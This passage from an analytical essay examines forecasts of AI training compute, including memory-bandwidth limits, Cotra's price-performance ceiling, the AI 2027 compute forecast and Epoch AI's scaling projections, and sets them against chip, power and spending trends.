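According to the article, the largest models took six months to train, and at 60% utilisation (the share of time the chips spend calculating), the GPUs spent about 2.5 of those months moving data to and from memory. Memory bandwidth had risen 30-fold in 20 years, or 18.5% a year. By the article's estimate, if bandwidth kept growing at that rate and the time spent moving data could at most double, training compute could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Extending the trend in chip speed would instead give a 128-fold increase by 2030, and extending the trend in training compute would give a 631-fold increase.

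These numbers contain two errors. Growth of 18.5% a year from the middle of 2023 gives a factor of 3.0 by 2030 and 16.5 by 2040, so the article's limits reflect only the growth in bandwidth. They omit the permitted doubling of memory time, which would raise them to about 6 and 33. The figure of 128 requires chip speed to double every year, but the article says it doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of about 10. Correcting both errors makes the gap between memory and arithmetic much smaller.

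The more important mistake was to apply the bandwidth trend for a single device to an entire training system. Every GPU has its own memory, so training on ten times as many GPUs, with the data divided among them, gives ten times the total memory bandwidth. The article considered this and objected that GPUs lose time exchanging data with one another. They do, but that limit depends on the network between them, not on the growth rate of memory bandwidth. Larger models also have larger matrices, which allow more arithmetic for each number loaded from memory.

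Training compute passed the article's threefold limit within two years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to use more than 10^26 operations. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 at possibly 3 × 10^26. Training compute had grown at least fivefold since GPT-4, and perhaps 15-fold, five years before 2030. These are outside estimates, since the companies don't publish the figures, but even the low one exceeds the limit.

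According to the same post, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s, and developers trained the later models on about 100,000 H100s. Based on each chip's bandwidth, total memory bandwidth rose 7-fold, from 48 million to 335 million gigabytes per second. The number of chips grew by a factor of 4.2 and the bandwidth of each chip by a factor of 1.7. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than peak arithmetic speed, which rose 14-fold, as the article expected, but training compute still grew.

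Memory on each chip has also improved faster than the article assumed. The article's 20-year trend is for DRAM in general, whereas datacenter GPUs use HBM. Four years after the H100's release, a single Rubin GPU has 5.7 to 6.6 times its memory bandwidth. The lower figure is based on the 19.2 terabytes per second on Nvidia's product page, and the higher on the 22 that Nvidia announced in January 2026. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Epoch AI data showing that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year. It adds that this figure leaves out chips that work entirely from on-chip SRAM, such as Groq's, which moves 150 terabytes per second.

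The article acknowledged that its forecast could be too low, because some programming techniques reduce memory traffic. One of them tripled the training speed of GPT-2. If such techniques loosened the memory limit by a factor of ten or more, it said, training compute might still grow a hundred- to a thousandfold by 2030. That estimate now looks much closer to the truth than the headline figure.

### Cotra's ceiling on price-performance

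The most influential AI forecast of the period did not use core counts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train an AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate depended on the price of computation, how much developers would spend on it and how efficiently their algorithms would use it.

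According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million. That is about 20 halvings, which would take 50 years at full pace. She expected progress to slow gradually, so the levelling-off extends to 2100.

*Transformative AI and Compute* describes how she thought the first 20 years might go. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of about 3, and chip designs for AI, including low-precision arithmetic, a factor of about 6. Three more factors of 2 would come from cheaper production and use, because a manufacturer that changes its designs less often can spread development costs over more chips and refine each design for longer. The total is a factor of 144, equivalent to the price of compute halving every 2.8 years. Moore's law in the narrow sense is therefore a minor part of her forecast,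 and slower technical progress makes some of the other gains larger.

Cotra's ceiling is far above Epoch AI's. At constant prices, the FP32 plateau would leave price-performance only 5 to 50 times as high as with the A100, whereas Cotra allowed for a millionfold gain. Much of the difference arises because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu held the type of chip constant and made no forecast of prices, while Cotra counted specialised designs and cheaper manufacturing. Neither ceiling follows from a law of physics that applies to computing in general. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra considered her hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

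Her assumed doubling time of 2.5 years has held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years among the fastest GPUs and every 2.07 years among those used for machine learning, which puts her figure about in the middle. The choice of arithmetic matters at least as much as the choice of chips. The same study lists a 2019 estimate with doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32 and 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 arithmetic.

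How actual gains compare with her sixfold allowance for better design also depends on precision. From the A100 to Rubin, speed per transistor only doubled at FP16, but it rose 18-fold for a user who moves from FP16 on the A100 to FP4 on Rubin. That is three times the gain she had allowed for over 20 years.

Cotra's ceiling of six orders of magnitude remains untested. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an Epoch AI estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.39 a year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 7, which is less than one order of magnitude.

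The ceiling may never matter much to the rest of Cotra's forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that her model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found her forecast close on both price-performance and spending. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she had expected to improve by about 30% a year and later estimates put at 200%. Hobbhahn had suspected this in 2022, and had also criticised her for using one fixed halving time for the price of computation instead of a range.

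Cotra's trend halves the price of computation every 2.5 years, making it about 4,000 times cheaper between 2020 and 2050. If price-performance had instead stopped at Epoch AI's FP32 plateau, computation in 2050 would cost roughly 80 to 800 times as much as on her trend, equivalent to 16 to 24 years of hardware progress at her assumed pace. This gap of two to three orders of magnitude is much smaller than the range of her estimates of how much computation such an AI would need, which ran from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations, or 13 orders of magnitude.

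## From the performance of one chip to the total compute available for AI

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Chips have improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Slower progress per chip will matter more once companies can no longer increase the number of chips and the length of training runs so quickly.

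### Two ways to break down AI compute

Forecasters who think in terms of budgets use this formula:

training compute = spending × price-performance

According to the dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If compute rises fivefold over the same period, compute per dollar rises about 1.4-fold.

The price in the formula includes the chip designer's profit. Suppose an H100 installed in a large datacenter costs $49,000, of which $34,000 is for the server. If 90% of the server's price were profit, an extreme assumption, and competition eliminated it, each dollar would buy about 2.7 times as much compute without any better chips. That equals about three years of progress at 1.4 times a year, but it can happen only once. Scarcity reduces how much compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had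 risen by about 30% that year, even though chips were improving.

Forecasters who start from physical supply use a longer formula:

training compute = speed per mm² of chip × total chip area × share used for the training run × training time

This leaves out whether anyone can afford the chips. It also hides shortages of parts that aren't measured in chip area, such as HBM stacks.

The two formulas also measure chip improvement differently. The supply formula treats Rubin's second die as more silicon, while a forecaster who counts packages would treat it as part of a faster chip, so the estimated yearly improvement depends on the unit counted. The last column below shows how far total compute would fall behind its trend after five years if that improvement stopped and the number of units kept growing as before.

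| Performance per | Yearly factor | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 | 10.5 times |
| Dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 7.3 times |
| Area of silicon | 1.35 | 4.5 times |
| Watt, 2010–2024 | 1.28 | 3.4 times |

The figure per chip comes from a study of AI supercomputers by Epoch AI, which found that the number of chips in the leading systems also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The figure per area comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress.

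### What happens if chips stop improving

Dean's forecast has three yearly growth factors: 1.35 for chip efficiency (speed per unit of area), 1.65 for the area of AI chips produced, and 1.5 for the leading company's share of the world's AI compute. Multiplied together, they give that company about 3.3 times as much compute each year. The table shows the effect of stopping growth in each of the three, one at a time.

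| Factor that stops growing | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 416 times | – |
| Chip efficiency | 2.48 | 93 times | 4.5 times |
| Leading company's share | 2.23 | 55 times | 7.6 times |
| Chip production | 2.03 | 34 times | 12 times |

Without any gain in chip efficiency, compute would still grow about 2.5-fold a year and would take 6.7 years to reach the level that the trend reaches in five. A slowdown is more plausible than a complete stop. If chip efficiency grew by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 1.35, compute after five years would be below the trend by a factor of only 1.8.

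A developer's share of the world's AI compute is the factor with the least room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would be 7.6 times as large after five years, which would take a 15% share past 100%. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

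Production of AI chips can keep rising quickly only while AI takes manufacturing capacity from other products. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production in 2023, which left plenty of capacity for AI to take. He expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in production after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

Chip efficiency has no limit as close as the 100% cap on market share, but some sources of efficiency gains are running out. The density gains that TSMC claims for its next two processes amount to about 17% a year until 2028, and number precision can be halved only twice more.

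Suppose the leading company's share stops growing and production grows by a factor of 1.25 a year. Total compute then grows by a factor of 1.69 a year with Dean's gain in chip efficiency and 1.25 without it. The shortfall after five years is still a factor of 4.5, but the delay is 6.7 years instead of 1.7 because the remaining growth is slower. On a logarithmic scale, chip efficiency accounts for 57% of the growth in this forecast, compared with a quarter in Dean's original.

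These calculations treat the factors as independent, which they aren't. If chips stopped improving, each additional unit of compute would need more power and packaging, so production might reach its limits sooner. But existing chips would stay competitive for longer, and manufacturers could make a fixed design more cheaply.

### Current growth in chips, power and spending

Epoch AI measures the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip by dividing the chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Most of the sales estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans about a factor of two.

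The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next chip generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

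Dividing the growth factor of 2.5 by the 1.49 for performance per dollar leaves 1.68 for growth in spending. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate finding that the largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better price-performance for 44%. The split is approximate because price-performance improves in jumps. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

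Adding hardware can matter much more for a single company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's datacenter capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its compute rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power rose 9.5-fold and compute per watt 1.8-fold, so about 80% of the growth, measured on a log scale, came from running more hardware.

The mix of chips can change quickly. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20% faster.

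Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, although it is only four times as fast as the H100 at FP16. Total compute in H100-equivalents could therefore jump as Rubin ships, but a developer that still trains in 16-bit formats would get less than half of that gain.

Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI included both in an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, and found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. By this measure, chips are improving faster than their arithmetic speed suggests.

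Individual sites have grown faster than the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, and projects that if this continues, the leading system of 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest known datacenter has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest now is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion before then, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

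### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Annual production would rise 12-fold between 2024 and 2027, from 5 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. More silicon would contribute a factor of 4.5 and more efficient chips a factor of 2.7, so about 60% of the growth would come from making more chips.

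He expected advanced packaging and HBM to limit production. He expected manufacturers to double their capacity for each every year, but newer chips to be about 1.2 times as hard to make, so output would grow about 1.65 times a year. He was right about the limits in the first year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM, rather than the supply of logic dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

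The forecast of total compute was also close. Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on how long installation takes. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, total sales will reach about 53 million by the end of that year, above Dean's forecast of 40 million.

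His forecast of how much of that compute would come from more chips and how much from better ones was less accurate. He expected Rubin to do 6,000 trillion FP16 operations per second on 2.4 times as much silicon as the H100. It does 4,000 trillion on about twice the H100's silicon, so FP16 speed per area doubled instead of rising 2.5-fold. But at 8 bits, speed per area rose about 4.5-fold, well above his forecast.

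Power use was much higher than he expected. He projected that AI datacenters would require 15 GW in 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, puts their capacity at about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. Part of the gap is the difference between capacity and actual demand, but it also suggests that the average H100-equivalent needed far more than the 750 watts in his table. Rubin should reduce the average sharply, because it uses about 2.5 kilowatts per chip including other equipment, or less than 300 watts per H100-equivalent.

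In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts and judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", with the size of the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it stressed how little companies disclose.

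In 2025 the group expected 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. It has since lowered that forecast to 300 GW, according to a draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, which extends the revised figure to about 370 GW in 2031. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. It estimates that the growth of AI compute has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold a year and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031.

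A forecast in gigawatts measures how much hardware is running, so compute grows faster than the forecast if performance per watt also improves. Going from 30 to 370 GW is a 12-fold increase. If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.28 a year for six years, compute grows about 54-fold. The additional hardware accounts for 63% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

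In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It considered only physical limits and did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a run.

Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of power. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected hardware to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes give a factor of 24. The remaining factor of about 200 would have to come from more power, bringing the total to about 6 gigawatts. On a logarithmic scale, more hardware contributes 63% of the increase, better chips and lower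 precision 24%, and longer training 13%.

The study gives these ranges for the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site or from one local grid | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

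Chip supply is now on track to exceed what such a training run requires. Epoch AI estimated that the run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so total supply would have to reach about 100 million if a single developer could get a fifth of it. At the current growth rate, cumulative sales will pass 100 million in 2027.

Power for AI has also grown faster than the study assumed. Its central projection was that US datacenters would have about 30 GW for AI by 2030. AI datacenters worldwide already had 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US, and if the US has a similar share of the power, it already had about 22 GW by then. Expected demand has also risen. A later paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

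It is harder to tell whether training runs themselves are on schedule. GPT-4.5's training run used perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations, about what fourfold annual growth since GPT-4 would have produced. If that was still the record in early 2026, as the AI Futures Project believed, the largest run would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year from then on to reach 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030. Companies have enough chips for larger runs but may prefer to use them for experiments, other kinds of training and serving customers.

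### What more chips can't replace

If compute grows 2.5-fold and performance per watt improves 1.28-fold each year, power use roughly doubles every year. Starting from 30 GW in early 2026, it would reach about 850 GW five years later. Without any improvement in performance per watt, it would reach about 2,900 GW, more than twice the generating capacity of the whole US. The current growth rate can't last that long in either case, but the efficiency of the chips determines how much compute a given power supply can support.

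Getting more power can take years even when developers can afford it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for new gas power plants, even with carbon capture, would raise developers' hardware costs by only about 20%. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new US power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

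Each additional chip also needs its own HBM and packaging, so buying more chips makes those shortages worse. TSMC planned to raise its output of the packaging used for AI chips from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month by the end of 2024. HBM makers grew early on partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, but the number of lines they can convert is limited. A faster chip relieves both shortages only if it does more work with the same memory and packaging.

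Communication between chips sets another limit. During training, chips process a batch of text in parallel, then combine their results to update the model's weights before they start the next batch. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size each additional token improves the model less, so a larger model needs more updates in sequence. Every update takes a minimum time that extra chips can't remove, just as extra cores don't shorten the serial part of a program in Amdahl's law.

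Distance alone is not a serious obstacle to spreading a training run across datacenters this decade. Epoch AI considered a deliberately pessimistic case in which datacenters across the US share one run over an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. With the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, that allows a run of about 6 × 10^31 operations, 300 times the size of the one projected for 2030.

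Bandwidth between sites becomes a limit sooner. Training a model with 16 trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, requires sending about 256 trillion bits per update with the standard method. A single switch that carries 51.2 trillion bits per second needs five seconds to carry them, which limits a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI expected developers to use many faster switches in parallel, which would raise the limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31. Adding fibre and switches is cheap compared with the chips, so this limit is easier to raise than the limit on power.

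Construction time may slow growth even where supplies are adequate. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a datacenter takes one to two years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year before investors can see whether the money was well spent. If OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay the cluster until about 2035.

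There was no sign of this slowdown a year later. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to the dashboard's current estimate, a gigawatt-scale datacenter takes about two years to build. Chip factories take longer, so the argument may still prove right at a larger scale.

### When spending growth slows

AI companies can't keep raising their spending this fast for long. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Five of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on track to spend more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of AI compute but still want four times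 as much each year, total spending has to rise about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $7 trillion in 2029.

Some forecasters expect price-performance to determine how fast compute grows once spending levels off, and to keep improving by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Others estimate growth from chip supply, assuming 30% more chip area and 20% more speed per unit of area each year. The table shows how long the compute of the largest training systems would take to grow 2,000-fold under these and some other assumptions.

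| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising at the recent pace | 3.55 | 6 |
| 30% more chip area, 20% more speed per area | 1.56 | 17 |
| Spending rises 10% a year, price-performance 1.4 | 1.54 | 18 |
| Spending flat, price-performance 1.4 | 1.4 | 23 |
| Spending flat, price-performance 1.2 | 1.2 | 42 |

The supply-based estimate is close to the spending-based estimate if spending grows modestly. Both methods assume that chips will keep improving at close to the historical rate.

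Critics of that assumption argue that chip progress depends on rising investment. Each new process generation takes more research than the last, and sales of AI chips pay for a growing part of it. If those sales stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and gains in efficiency could fall to almost nothing. Compute would then lose both its sources of growth, higher spending and more efficient chips, at about the same time.

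Defenders of the 1.4 figure reply that price-performance has improved for decades while the sources of improvement kept changing, so nobody should expect to name the next sources far in advance. Sales of phones and other products also fund research into new processes. Datacenters can become cheaper too, for example through denser racks that need less building and cabling per chip, and competition can reduce Nvidia's profit margin.

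The boom since 2022 is a partial test of the critics' argument. Spending on AI chips has risen enormously, but price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023, only slightly faster than the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's GPUs from 2007 to 2025. If progress responded quickly to investment, it should have accelerated more. But new manufacturing processes take many years to develop, so much of the benefit may not have arrived yet and could support chip progress into the 2030s, even if spending levels off before then. The critics' argument is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years after a slowdown.

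Total compute would keep growing for some time after spending levelled off, because new chips add to those already installed. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. If annual spending then stayed constant and no chips wore out, the stock would grow fourfold over the next five years with no improvement in price-performance, and about tenfold if price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year.
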